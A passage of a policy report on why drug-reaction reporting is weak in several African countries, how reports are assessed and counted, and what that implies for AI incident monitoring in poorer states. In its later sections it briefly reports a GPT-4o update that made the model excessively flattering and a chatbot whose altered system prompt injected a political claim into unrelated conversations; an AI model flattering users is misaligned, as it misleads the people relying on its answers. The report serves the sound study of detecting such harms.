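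| Fear of blame | 14% saw a risk to their career | 25% cited legal consequences | – |
| Doubt about the cause | 64% would report only if sure | 26% | 52% found it hard to judge |
| No reply or visible result | 45% did not know how anyone used the reports | 31% cited lack of confidence in the system | – |

The survey questions differed, so only large differences in the results mean much. Many staff everywhere don't know the reporting system. In Tshwane, 65% of staff said their clinic had the form, but 12% could say where it was and 9% knew where to send it.

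Lack of time is harder to interpret. The Ugandan staff, who saw 41 patients a day on average, were answering about themselves, but the pharmacists were explaining why reactions go unreported in general, and people may find it easier to say that colleagues are too busy. Questionnaires probably understate fear, since few people like to admit to it. Health workers in a training project in Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo feared lawsuits, and thought that reporting an abscess where they had given an injection would make them look unskilled.

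Nearly two-thirds of the Ugandan staff said they would report only if they were sure that the medicine was responsible. This suggests a misunderstanding, because a case report needs only suspicion, and establishing the cause is the national centre's job. The Ghanaian regulator had told pharmacists this at its workshops, but many still held back from reporting.

Getting no reply also discourages people from reporting. Of 22 Ugandan respondents who had reported to the national centre, five got a reply. The AIDS Treatment Information Centre, which advises clinicians on HIV medicines, replied to 12 of the 20 who had reported to it. None of the 12 who had told their district health director got a reply.

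All this evidence is self-reported, and some of it is inconsistent. In Tshwane, 36.5% of staff said they kept copies of the forms they had submitted, but only 16% had ever reported anything, and just three people could attach a copy. Of the pharmacists around Accra who had not reported a reaction, 83% blamed a lack of paper forms, although the regulator had already set up an electronic system.

Reviews of such surveys have the same weakness. *Assessing the effectiveness and challenges of adverse drug reaction reporting systems*, which covers 65 studies in 28 countries, concludes that awareness, training and infrastructure are the main barriers in poorer countries, while habits and organisational problems dominate in richer ones. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, set out to update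 a 2009 review that found knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting. But nurses learn how the system works by reporting reactions, so knowledge may partly be a result of reporting. Only an attempt to change knowledge can show how much it affects reporting.

### What happened when someone tried to change it

The best-documented attempt to increase reporting began in three African countries in 2016. GSK, a British drug and vaccine company, and PATH, a global health non-profit, worked with the health ministries to train clinic staff where they worked. Local mentors then kept visiting and phoning the staff. *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance* (Stegmann, Jusot and colleagues, 2022) describes the results.

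When the project began, Malawi had no national centre and no working system. Between 2000 and 2016 it had collected 22 reports, never more than ten in a year. In the first 18 months of the project it collected 228, and after 30 months the total was 511. By then the project had trained more than 1,000 health workers. It had also replaced the three-page form, which staff disliked, with a one-page form, and some staff could send reports by WhatsApp.

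The project had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the training, the mentors, the shorter form or the appointment of a national coordinator. Reports from the whole African region were also climbing in those years, from about 103,500 in September 2015 to 415,700 in October 2023, according to Menang and colleagues. But a country that goes from one or two reports a year to 150 has done more than follow a regional trend, and I think the project deserves most of the credit.

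The rise was large only relative to where Malawi started. In the last 12 of the 30 months, the country collected 283 reports, or about 16 per million people, compared with the yardstick of 200 per million. Only two of the first 228 reports reached the national centre within the 48-hour target, and most took one to two months. The national coordinator started six months late and left after a year. The 511 reports came in while mentors were still visiting, so we cannot infer from them what clinics did once the visits stopped.

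The evidence from the other two countries is weaker. In Côte d'Ivoire the project trained 1,247 people in the Abidjan region between August 2018 and January 2020, and about 80% of the reports in that period came from facilities with trained staff. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reporting increased, and busy hospitals would have sent more reports even without the training. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo the project trained 102 people and received 42 reports in seven months before the pandemic ended it. Legal agreements with the ministries delayed the training by 18 months in Côte d'Ivoire and nearly two years in the Congo.

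Uganda's experience suggests that training alone can achieve little. In 2010 the country trained 30 trainers, and by 2011 it had 14 regional centres, each with trained staff and at least one supervision visit a year. The reporting rate was still only six per million people. In 2012 the national centre began asking staff who treated particular groups of patients to watch for reactions, and reports rose from 183 to 413. There were 128 reports in the first half of 2013, which suggests that the new scheme had already become less effective.

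Survey results differ on whether trained people report more. Trained doctors around Accra reported more than untrained ones. Of the 15 pharmacists who had reported a reaction, 13 had been trained, but the link between training and reporting was no longer statistically significant once Osei and colleagues adjusted for other differences. With only 15 reporters, the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

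Some regulators now recognise active reporters as well as training them. In 2025 Ethiopia's regulator, EFDA, brought in 94 reporters over two rounds to share experiences and draw up plans, and honoured the most active, according to its *PV Newsletter Quarter 2 December 2025* (2025). It is too early to say whether this will increase reporting.

Egypt has the clearest lasting gain. Its reports rose from 13,012 in 2021 to 39,767 in 2025, or over 300 per million people. The Egyptian Drug Authority describes the increase as consistent and credits its own awareness work and its collection of reports from many sources. Nobody ran a trial there either, but an increase that lasts for years is harder to explain as a short-term effect of a workshop.

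### Phones and patients

A phone app can remove the delay that held up paper reports in Ho and Malawi. Rwanda's medicines regulator introduced an app called VigiMobile that lets health facilities report in real time, and it considers its data faster and more reliable as a result (Rwanda FDA, 2026). An app does less for someone who has never heard of the reporting system. In Ghana, health workers can report online and patients can report by app or text message, but in Ho only 18 of 41 health staff knew about the system and how a report travels through it. In Uganda, 68% of staff said they would be more likely to report if there were an easier method, but so far there are more statements of intent like this than counts of actual reports.

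The same apps let regulators ask patients directly. Patients matter more than the design of most reporting systems suggests, because nurses learn of many of the reactions they detect from patients. In the Ugandan survey, the odds that a health worker had suspected a reaction in the past month were 19 times as high if a patient had complained of one, a far stronger association than for any other factor.

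Jacobs, Ampadu and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of Ghanaian patients to the reporting of adverse drug reactions*, surveyed 572 people who had just collected medicine at 28 pharmacies and shops in four regions of Ghana. Of the 491 who knew what a side effect was, 38% had had one, and two-thirds of those had reported it, mostly to a doctor. So most people were willing to report side effects, but only 16 of the 491, about 3%, knew how to use the regulator's own reporting system for patients. The regulator had launched its patient campaign in June 2016, only months before the survey, so low awareness was to be expected.

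Jacobs and the team then interviewed patients who had had a reaction and analysed 31 of the interviews. Of these patients, 26 had recognised the reaction themselves, usually because it began soon after they took the medicine. About half could not name the medicine because they had forgotten it, never known it or taken several at once. Most spoke up because they wanted the symptoms to stop, and few thought of warning others. Doctors can help with the symptoms, which may explain why patients tell them about reactions much more often than they tell regulators. Governments still encourage patients to report. During its medicine safety week in 2025, Eritrea's health ministry told the public that it relies on patients' reports (allAfrica, *Safe Medicines*, 2025).

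### The vaccine surge

The COVID-19 vaccines prompted the largest reporting drive that most poor countries have ever had. In December 2020 the WHO's vaccine safety advisers recommended, as a new minimum standard, that each country report at least one serious illness after vaccination per million inhabitants each year, whether or not the vaccine caused it. In *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring*, Blau, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used VigiBase to count the countries and territories that met this standard.

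| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WHO regions (214, then 215 countries) | 51 | 111 | 92 |
| African Region (47) | 3 | 28 | 22 |
| Eastern Mediterranean Region (22) | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| South-East Asia Region (11) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| European Region (54) | 36 | 43 | 41 |

In the African Region, 25 more countries met the standard in 2021 than in 2020, but the number fell by six the next year. Blau and co-authors attribute the rise largely to extra money and technical support, and say the fall was probably due to fewer vaccination campaigns and less intensive monitoring. Some of the rise would have happened without that support, because a country that suddenly vaccinates millions of adults will have more illness after vaccination to report. The standard is also very low, since a country of 30 million people meets it with 30 reports a year.

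Even so, the increase from three countries to 22 shows that national offices that had sent almost nothing to VigiBase could send it serious cases within a year when they had money and a reason to do so. But vaccination programmes and regulators were still divided, and in 2022 only 57 of 215 countries drew on both for their national figures.

### Eritrea and Nigeria

Eritrea, one of the poorest countries in the world, has kept up a high rate of reporting for years. On 9 August 2022, VigiBase contained 303,196 reports from low- and middle-income countries in the African Region. Eritrea had supplied 7.9% of them, and Nigeria, which has a far larger population, had supplied 11.5%.

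| | Eritrea | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports up to August 2022 | about 23,950 | about 34,870 |
| Population in 2022 (United Nations estimates) | 3.7 million | 218 million |
| Reports per million people | about 6,500 | about 160 |

Per person, Eritrea had sent about 40 times as many reports. Its population is uncertain, but even at six million the ratio would be about 25. These ratios compare totals over many years. Eritrea became a full member of the WHO programme in April 2012, when its health ministry revived the national centre, according to WHO Africa. Averaged over the ten years since then, its total is roughly 650 reports per million people a year. *Eritrean Pharmacovigilance System* (Russom, Bahta and Debesai, 2021) gives a close average of 646 for 2014 to 2019, more than three times the yardstick.

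Part of the explanation is how the centre treats the people who report. It sends each of them quick feedback and gives awards to the best, and even staff in remote clinics receive certificates or letters of thanks. It also developed standard courses for health workers to take before their first posting. *Stakeholders' Perspective on the Integration of Pharmacovigilance Activities into the Eritrean Healthcare*, by Abraham, Tesfagaber and Tesfamariam, reports much of this from 11 interviews with officials from disease programmes, regional medical offices and the WHO.

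The other part is that Eritrea collects reports where large numbers of people take the same medicine on the same day. A measles and rubella vaccination campaign produced about 1,000 reports and a meningitis campaign about 3,600. By September 2019 the centre had another 2,579 from the mass treatment of a parasitic disease with praziquantel, 65% of all such reports in VigiBase. Together these make up about 7,200 reports, or up to 30% of everything Eritrea had sent by 2022. Reports of the same kind sat in the municipal health office in Ho, but Eritrea's disease programmes worked closely with the national centre, which forwarded their reports.

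The campaigns inflate Eritrea's figure, since many of these reactions were probably mild and familiar. But even without the campaigns, Eritrea would have sent about 4,500 reports per million people, roughly 28 times Nigeria's rate.

The centre also benefited politically because the medicines regulator that houses it reports directly to the health minister. Advice on what to copy from Eritrea should allow for the country's small size. A centre with a handful of staff can write to every reporter in a country of under four million people, while Nigeria would need a network of regional offices to do the same.

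The interviewees also complained of irregular training, few refresher courses, high staff turnover and the lack of a designated safety officer at each level of the health service. The disease programmes could not access the data they had helped to collect. One interviewee said that hospital doctors lacked motivation to report, although about 71% of doctors in a 2017 national survey said they had done so. Two of the three researchers work for the regulator that runs the centre, which may have softened some of the criticism. The reports did lead to findings, including about 30 signals.

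### When there is no nurse

Almost all the gains in reporting described so far came through health workers. A nurse who hands over a medicine may see the patient again, knows roughly how the illness should progress, has some duty to report problems, and may have a form for doing so. When someone in Lagos asks a chatbot about a rash, or a lender's software turns down a market trader in Dhaka, nobody is in that position. The company that built the product may be the only other party to the exchange, and it does not see what happens afterwards.

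Patients in Ghana could recognise a drug reaction because they knew they had taken a tablet and when they took it. People often don't know they have dealt with an AI system. A trader may hear only that the bank has said no, and a job applicant may hear nothing. Those who do know may be unable to name the system, just as half of the Ghanaian patients could not name their medicine. They may have only a WhatsApp number, or the logo of a clinic that bought the software from someone else. A useful form would therefore ask for the number, a screenshot and the date, and leave an official to identify the product.

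Other harms are spread so thinly that no single case looks wrong, as with the credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes. Suppose 5,000 people from one district apply for small loans, and such a model wrongly refuses 3% of them, or 150 people. If they reported at the median rate for drug reactions, there would be nine reports from the district, which might be enough for an official to notice. But the 150 can't tell a wrongful refusal from a fair one, so probably none of them would report. Training, feedback and free text messages would not change that. Somebody has to compare refusals across districts, which is a task for active monitoring.

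A third party might notice many harms that fall between obvious accidents and invisible patterns. Several groups already hear from people who have been harmed.

| Possible reporter | What they might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | Injury or illness after bad advice | Staff seldom ask about AI |
| Banks and mobile money firms | Refused loans, blocked accounts, fraud with cloned voices | They may be reporting their own systems |
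| Teachers | Wrong answers or marks, distress after chatbot use | No duty to report and no office to tell |
| Telecom helplines | Scams, complaints about automated services | Operators close a call without recording a cause |
| Consumer bodies | Similar complaints about several firms | Few staff, and little presence outside the capital |
| Journalists | Striking individual cases | They look for stories and skip routine harm |

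Clinics are the obvious place to start collecting reports of physical harm, because they already have a reporting chain, though a poor one. But most nurses do not yet report drug reactions, and reporting on chatbots would be an additional duty. Eritrea's record suggests that they will report if someone asks them at the right moment and replies to their reports. The 64% of Ugandan staff who wanted to be sure about the cause would probably be even more hesitant about an AI system, so whoever asks should make clear that a suspicion is enough.

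Banks are the only ones in the table who know which decisions their software makes. But as with the health workers in Malawi and injection abscesses, a report may count against the person who writes it. A quarter of the pharmacists around Accra thought that fear of bad publicity for the pharmacy kept reactions from being reported, and a bank has more to lose. I would not expect companies to report voluntarily on their own systems, though a bank may be quite willing to report fraud that someone else's AI made possible.

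Helplines and consumer bodies can offer people something in return for reporting, which a national AI office could not. Ghanaian patients told doctors about reactions because doctors could help. A caller who wants an account unblocked will explain what happened in detail, and the operator could add one question about whether a machine was involved. The caller need not care about AI safety or know that an incident register exists. Operators would still need someone to send the records to, or they will pile up as the deworming reports did in Ho.

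There is very little direct evidence on whether AI users would report harm if they could. The regular contributors to the AI Incident Database are enthusiasts who send in news stories, so their behaviour is almost no guide to what a chatbot user in Accra would do after getting bad advice. The evidence from the Ghanaian patients is a better, though imperfect, guide. It suggests that people will tell someone they know and trust who can do something about the problem.

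A government could find out cheaply how many people have suspected harm from AI and how many of them have told anyone. These are the two most important numbers, and the Ugandan questionnaire, which took less than half an hour to fill in, produced both for medicines. A statistics office could ask a few hundred mobile phone users the same two questions about AI, and a third about whom they told.

When a government introduces an AI tool itself, it can arrange for someone to collect reports from the start. A ministry that gives tutoring software to schools or dosing software to clinics has a list of users and employs staff who visit them. It can train users before they first log in, as Eritrea trained health workers before their first posting, and ask about problems at every visit, as Eritrea's vaccination teams did during campaigns. This approach doesn't cover chatbots that people download themselves.

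## Turning reports into findings

The nurse's form gives the national centre only a suspicion that the medicine caused the reaction. A few clinicians can judge the case by itself, which is called causality assessment. Analysts can also count the report with others to check whether the medicine and the reaction appear together more often than chance would explain, which is the usual statistical method of signal detection. The arithmetic is simple, but this method needs many more reports than most poor countries have.

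### Judging one case

The safety committees that Menang and colleagues asked about use WHO tools to assess causality. The best known, the WHO-UMC scale (named after the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre), has six categories.

| Category | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other medicine can explain the reaction, it eases plausibly after the patient stops the medicine, and it is a specific, recognised kind of reaction. If there is still doubt, it must also return when the patient takes the medicine again |
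| Probable | The timing is reasonable, another explanation is unlikely, and the reaction eases after the patient stops |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another medicine could also explain the reaction |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and something else offers a plausible explanation |
| Conditional | Assessors need more information and expect to get it |
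| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it |

Suppose the nine-year-old girl whose neck and jaw locked was taking artesunate-amodiaquine for malaria. The spasm began two days after the first dose, so the timing fits a reaction to the medicine. But tetanus or severe malaria could also explain it, as could metoclopramide, a common medicine for vomiting that sometimes causes this kind of spasm in children. If the clinic gave her metoclopramide too, the case is only "possible".

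If the form has no entry for other medicines, someone has to phone the clinic. If the nurse says the girl took nothing else, had her tetanus vaccinations and was well the next morning, the case becomes "probable".

A report like this will hardly ever be rated "certain". No doctor would give the girl the tablets again to see whether her jaw locks, although she may well catch malaria next year and get the same medicine from a different clinic. Even the evidence from stopping the drug is weak, because the full course lasts only three days, amodiaquine's main breakdown product stays in the blood long after the last tablet, and the clinic probably treated the spasm as well. The categories rank cases by confidence but do not give probabilities, and two careful committees can put the same report in different categories.

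An assessor who needs missing details has to call the nurse soon, while the nurse still remembers the case. Masuka and Khoza (2020), in *An analysis of the trends, characteristics, scope, and performance*, examined the 4,071 reports that Zimbabwe sent to VigiBase between 1993 and 2017. Most forms were well filled in, with a median completeness score of 0.90 out of 1, but 23% gave no outcome, so an assessor could not tell whether the patient had recovered. The median time between the reaction and the report's entry in VigiBase was 548 days. Zimbabwe's regulator assesses cases before uploading them, so it must have seen many of them earlier, but other countries could not see them until they were uploaded.

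### Counting what is out of proportion

The second method, disproportionality analysis, compares how often a reaction appears in reports on one medicine with how often it appears across a database covering many medicines and reactions. If 2% of all reports mention muscle spasm but 25% of the reports on one medicine do, that medicine deserves a closer look.

The measure that the Uppsala centre developed for VigiBase is the information component, or IC. Gauffin (2025), in *Disproportionality Functions for Pharmacovigilance*, the manual of a free software package, defines it as follows:

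IC = log2((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

O is the observed number of reports that mention both the medicine and the reaction. E is the number to expect if the two had nothing to do with each other:

E = (reports on the medicine × reports of the reaction) / all reports in the database

The logarithm is to base 2, so an IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, an IC of 1 means roughly twice as many, and an IC of 2 roughly four times as many. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts reduces the chance that a few stray reports produce a high score. If a single report arrives where analysts expected 0.001, the plain ratio is 1,000, but with 0.5 added to both counts it is about 3.

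Small counts are still unreliable, so analysts also calculate the lower end of a 95% interval around the IC. The manual derives this from a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a count. An approximation that anyone can enter in a spreadsheet appears in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops that uses American reports:

lower bound = IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

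Both subtracted terms shrink as O grows. In the study, a combination counts as a potential signal if it has at least three reports and a lower bound above zero.

Now suppose a country has 500 reports in total. Eight are about the malaria medicine and 12 describe muscle spasms, including two that do both. Spasms appear in 2.4% of all reports, so E is 2.4% of eight, or 0.19. O is 2, more than ten times E. The IC is log2(2.5 / 0.69), or 1.85. The lower bound is 1.85 − 2.09 − 0.51, or −0.74, which is below zero, so there is no signal.

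The next table shows what happens if countries with identical figures combine their reports.

| | One country | Two countries | Six countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reports on the medicine | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| Reports of the reaction | 12 | 24 | 72 |
| Reports of both (O) | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Expected reports (E) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.15 |
| IC | 1.85 | 2.35 | 2.92 |
| Lower bound | −0.74 | 0.58 | 1.94 |
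| Signal? | No | Yes | Yes |

The ratio of observed to expected reports is about 10.4 in every column, but confidence in the signal rises as more countries pool their reports. Two countries are enough to produce a signal, and six produce a strong one. Real countries' reports differ in quality and in the medicines they cover, so actual pooling works less neatly than this.

Two reports can never produce a signal, because the lower bound would be −0.27 even if E were zero. Three reports can if E is below about a third. (The manual says the count must exceed three, but its formula allows three.) Analysts who use simpler ratios need a separate rule that sets a minimum number of reports. For example, the proportional reporting ratio for the single country is 12.3, which looks alarming but is based on only two reports. By default, the software leaves the result blank when there are fewer than three.

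In a small database, a single form can decide whether there is a signal. If one more report of a child with a spasm after the malaria medicine is added to the single country's database, the lower bound rises from −0.74 to 0.19 and there is a signal. The same thing happens if a clerk enters one of the two existing forms twice, so a centre with 500 reports should check for duplicates before it announces anything. The reports missing from the district office in Ho could also easily have decided the matter either way.

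### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation does not give the rate of spasms among treated children. The 12 reports from the six countries could come from 10,000 treated children or from ten million, because the database has no record of anyone who took the medicine and was fine. It also leaves out children whose spasms nobody reported. A ministry can partly make up for this if it knows how many courses of treatment it bought, but that number comes from the medical stores, not the reports.

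A disproportionate number of reports does not establish a cause either. A medicine can attract extra reports because a newspaper ran a story about it, or because the disease it treats causes the same symptoms. High fever can set off convulsions in small children, and a busy nurse might describe one as a spasm. Someone still has to read the 12 reports one by one and ask the same questions the committee asked about the girl.

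The expected number can also be wrong, because it depends on what else is in the database. In Zimbabwe, 63% of the reports involved HIV medicines. Breast enlargement in men, a known effect of the HIV medicine efavirenz, appeared 418 times, in about one report in ten. Suppose the country then introduces a heart medicine with the same side effect, and five of the first 20 reports on it mention breast enlargement. E is 20 × 418 / 4,071, or 2.05, and the lower bound is −0.46, so there is no signal. In a database where one report in a hundred mentioned breast enlargement, the same five reports would give a lower bound of 1.41, above the threshold. Analysts call this effect masking. They can correct for it by leaving the HIV medicines out of the comparison, but they have to notice it first.

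Many African databases probably have this weakness, because donors paid for monitoring in some disease programmes but not others. In Zimbabwe, a targeted scheme involving HIV and tuberculosis clinics supplied 71.5% of all reports. Ordinary spontaneous reporting, which covers every other medicine, supplied 11.9%.

### How many countries analyse what they collect

In the survey by Menang and colleagues, procedures for analysing reports were much rarer than procedures for collecting them. Half of the 50 respondents did not know what share of the reports in their national database had been analysed.

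Of the 26 respondents who thought their country had adequate capacity for analysis, only nine could confirm that somebody analysed the reports the safety committee did not see and name who did it. These are counts of respondents, not countries, and some of the respondents worked for universities or companies and may not have known. But 31 of the 50 respondents worked for a regulator or a national centre, so unfamiliarity with the system can explain only some of the gap.

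The interviewees mostly blamed missing procedures rather than a lack of skill. A representative of a technical agency said that the capacity was there but "logistics and procedures are missing". Menang and her co-authors also think that the committees have held back analysis. Because outside experts judge the cases, the centre's own staff never learn to. According to one interviewee, not all committees realise that their responsibility extends beyond causality assessment. The researchers suggest that trained staff take over the milder cases, signal detection and the regular review of totals, while the committee advises on difficult cases. This would cost little, since the staff are already there, and would make the centre less dependent on funding for committee meetings.

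Some countries began to analyse their reports because people asked what the forms were for. One regulator recalled the question "where are the fruits". Analysis therefore matters for reporting too. Nearly half of the Ugandan health workers did not know how their reports were used, and a centre that never analyses reports has no findings to share with the people who send them.

Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *A Systematic Review of Pharmacovigilance Systems in Developing Countries*. They collected 21 studies, published between 2012 and 2021, that evaluated monitoring in 51 countries, and scored each country on the 63 indicators in the WHO manual. The average score was 14.86, and no country scored above 26. Countries averaged 9.27 on the 27 core indicators and 5.59 on the 36 complementary ones. They did better on structures, such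 as having a monitoring centre and a reporting form, than on activities and results.

The averages exaggerate the failure. A country got a point for an indicator only if a study gave clear, relevant information on it. If Niger had found ten signals but no researcher had counted them, for example, it would still get zero for that indicator. The score therefore partly measures how closely outsiders have looked. The ranking of structures above activities and results is more believable because it matches the survey, although results are also harder for a visiting researcher to document.

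A centre that analyses its reports can make important findings. One regulator told the interviewers that its staff had identified more than 35 signals, and another said its country had recalled about 75 products based on its own safety data. The two published signals from Eritrea and Uganda also illustrate the value of local analysis.

Few people in Europe or North America take artesunate-amodiaquine, the medicine in Eritrea's signal, so regulators there would have had almost no cases to analyse. If Eritrea and its neighbours had not looked for the signal, probably no one else would have. The reaction, involuntary muscle movements, also suits the method. Few other things make a child's jaw lock, so the expected number of reports is low and a handful stands out.

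Uganda's signal, high blood sugar in people taking the HIV medicine dolutegravir, was harder to pick out. Many adults develop high blood sugar without taking any medicine, and researchers expect diabetes to become much more common among people with HIV. A Ugandan nurse who sees one such patient has no particular reason to suspect the tablets. But dolutegravir is used worldwide, so other countries could check the finding against their own patients, which they could hardly do with Eritrea's.

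### The same questions about a dosing tool

The committee's questions can also be asked about an AI system. In the earlier example, a tablet tool suggests ten times the right dose for a feverish toddler. Suppose the nurse gives that dose and the child falls ill.

| What the assessor asks | Girl and malaria medicine | Toddler and dosing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm follow use? | Yes, after two days | Yes, within hours |
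| Could something else explain it? | Tetanus, severe malaria, another medicine | The nurse may have mistyped the weight or misread the answer |
| Did it stop when use stopped? | Yes, but the clinic also treated it | Tells the assessor nothing, since an overdose wears off anyway |
| Does it come back on a second try? | Nobody would test this on purpose | Anyone can enter the same question again without risk |
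| Which product was it exactly? | The name and batch number are on the pack | The model version and its settings, which the clinic probably cannot see |

The overdose clearly made the child ill, but the committee has to find out whether the tool caused the overdose. If the nurse typed 120 kilograms for a 12-kilogram child, the error was hers, although a well-designed tool would have questioned the entry. If she typed 12, the tool was at fault. One line in the log of what users enter and what the system answers would show which weight she typed, but the log is probably on a server in another country.

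Repeating the test is the one point on which AI is easier to assess than medicines. An official can enter the same question again, but one correct answer doesn't rule out a fault, because many systems vary their replies. If the tool makes the mistake once in 50 tries, an official who enters the question 20 times has about a one in three chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about 150 tries. A clerk could do that in a day or two, so a health ministry can test a suspected fault in software far more cheaply than a suspected drug reaction, but only while the same version is still running.

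AI model versions often do not last long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Even with all its logs and training records, the company could only tentatively explain the problem as the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial. If a report of harm from that version had taken as long as the median Zimbabwean report took to reach VigiBase, it would have arrived in late October 2026, nearly 18 months after the version was withdrawn.

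A product can also change while the model underneath stays the same. In May 2025 someone altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that its developer, xAI, adds to every conversation. Grok then began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. A report that gave only the correct model and version number would not have identified the cause.

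Sometimes a system fails even though nothing about it has changed. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that looks up each customer's past orders, but falls back on generic advice when the link to the order records is overloaded. A clinic tool that consults a national dosing guide over a weak mobile connection might fail in the same way, but only on rainy afternoons and in remote districts. An assessor in the capital with a good connection would not see the failure.

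Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such failures into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the product, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as the weak connection or an unclear request. Cognitive errors are the system's own mistakes in a particular case, such as misreading the weight. To tell them apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documents about the system or access to it, and information about any outside tools it uses. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep this information and hand it over on request. A government can insist on this for a tool it buys, but not easily for a chatbot that citizens download.

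A small country could start with a simpler form than the European Commission's, asking only for the date, the time and the clinic's account name. The Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, asks for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. A nurse can copy a drug's batch number from the box, but her tablet may not display the AI tool's version. If the developer keeps proper records, it can use the date and time to work out which version was running and, with the account name, find the conversation. These logs contain patients' details, so the clinic would need rules on who may see them.

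### Why counting works badly for AI

Disproportionality analysis requires only a list of products, a list of harms and the number of reports on each. AI incident reports could supply all three, and the formula isn't specific to drugs. But four practical problems make it harder to apply to AI.

The first problem is again the number of versions. In the example above, 12 reports on one medicine were enough for a strong signal. If 12 reports are spread evenly over six successive versions of a chatbot, no version can produce a signal, because two reports are never enough. An analyst can pool the versions as though they were one medicine, but if only one version had a fault, the reports on the other five will dilute its signal.

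A few products may also account for most of the reports. The observed number for a product and a harm cannot exceed the total number of reports of that harm, so the ratio O/E can be at most the number of all reports divided by the number about that product. If 60% of a country's AI reports concern one popular chatbot, its ratio cannot go above 1.67, even if no other product is ever reported for the harm. The lower bound would rise above zero only after 22 reports of the harm, all about that chatbot. Harms from the most widely used system would therefore be the hardest to detect, and a person reading the file would have noticed the problem long before the 22nd report.

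Third, reports on AI are less independent of each other than reports on medicines. Children react to a medicine individually, but a faulty update sent to 3,000 clinics reaches all of them on the same day. The formula for the lower bound assumes that reports arrive more or less independently, so it would make signals from AI reports look more certain than they are. In two sets of AI incidents that Abraham, Chen and colleagues analysed in 2026, the monthly counts varied 12 to 14 times as much as that assumption allows, though some of this was growth over time.

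The fourth obstacle is the lack of usage figures, which also makes the counts in public databases hard to interpret. A ministry can look up how many treatments it bought, but according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, usage figures for most AI systems either do not exist or are not public.

Software partly makes up for this, because a fault that somebody has reproduced is present in every copy of that version. One well-investigated case can therefore justify a warning to all 3,000 clinics, which a single case of jaw spasm almost never could. When a medicine harms one user in 10,000, investigators have to count cases, because each case is ambiguous on its own and most users never react.

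### A few dozen reports a year

A lower-income state that sets up AI incident reporting now will probably receive a few dozen reports a year at first. Malawi had collected 22 reports on medicines in 16 years. Researchers have proposed two ways to analyse AI incidents, and only one of them suits an office that receives so few reports.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) proposes treating each type of AI harm like an infectious disease that passes through six phases. The harm starts with no recorded occurrence, then occurs rarely, expands rapidly, becomes endemic without effective controls, is brought under control while still endemic, and finally becomes rare and stays under control. Each phase would call for a different response, such as watching the news for a rare harm or starting investigations when one is expanding rapidly.

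To assign a phase, their statistical model corrects the monthly count of incidents for late reporting, media attention and the amount of use. They tested it on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision and the distance their cars drive. The AI Incident Database supplied 75 incidents over 128 months, 57% of which had none. They then compared the phases the model derived from these incidents with those it derived from California's compulsory reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Agreement was 0.062 on a standard measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

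Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should assign the phases, using the model's output as one input among several. They then read the incident reports and identified three turning points, including Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of the three matched important shifts in the compulsory data. That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the industry's history, an advantage that a panel assessing a harm as it developed would not have.

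Their second case, deepfake fraud and similar abuse, had 296 incidents and no official figures to check them against. After adjustment, the estimated turning point was March 2022, about a year before the raw count rose sharply. The researchers estimated use of deepfake tools by counting the "stars" that programmers had given to eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those counts are worldwide, so they would not help an official in Accra estimate how many people use such tools in Ghana.

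Suppose that a country gets 40 reports a year, an average of four for each of ten types of harm. The model failed on the self-driving series, which had seven. Disproportionality analysis would not do much better. If ten of the 40 reports concern one chatbot, eight describe bad medical advice and five are about both, E is 2 and the lower bound is −0.42. That is not a signal, even though half of the reports about that chatbot concern medical advice. An official could read all 40 reports in an afternoon and would see the pattern.

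Single-incident causal analysis, the other approach, does not need a large number of reports. An investigator takes one event and works out what happened and why, using the three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues describe or a similar scheme. Drug safety committees already do similar work, and a country with a working committee could add an engineer or two to it. Forty reports a year might include five or ten serious enough to investigate, which even a committee that meets quarterly could manage. Sidhu and colleagues also mention work that uses language models to extract candidate causes from written incident reports. This could save a small office some time, but someone would still need to check the log to confirm a cause inferred from a short report.

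The weak point of causal analysis is that it depends on the developer. It needs only one case, but it may also need records that a foreign company has no duty to supply. Phase-based monitoring can run entirely on public data, but too little of it exists. If the ministry bought the tool, the contract can settle in advance which records the developer must supply. If people downloaded a chatbot themselves, the investigator may have only the family's phone, a screenshot, and the option of asking the current version the same question 150 times.

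Expert panels could still be useful once a year if they also considered reports from other countries. A few people from the central bank, the telecoms regulator and the police could read local cases of fraud with cloned voices alongside foreign ones and judge whether the problem is still rare or is spreading quickly. Banks keep records of fraud, so there might be usable figures for this type of harm.

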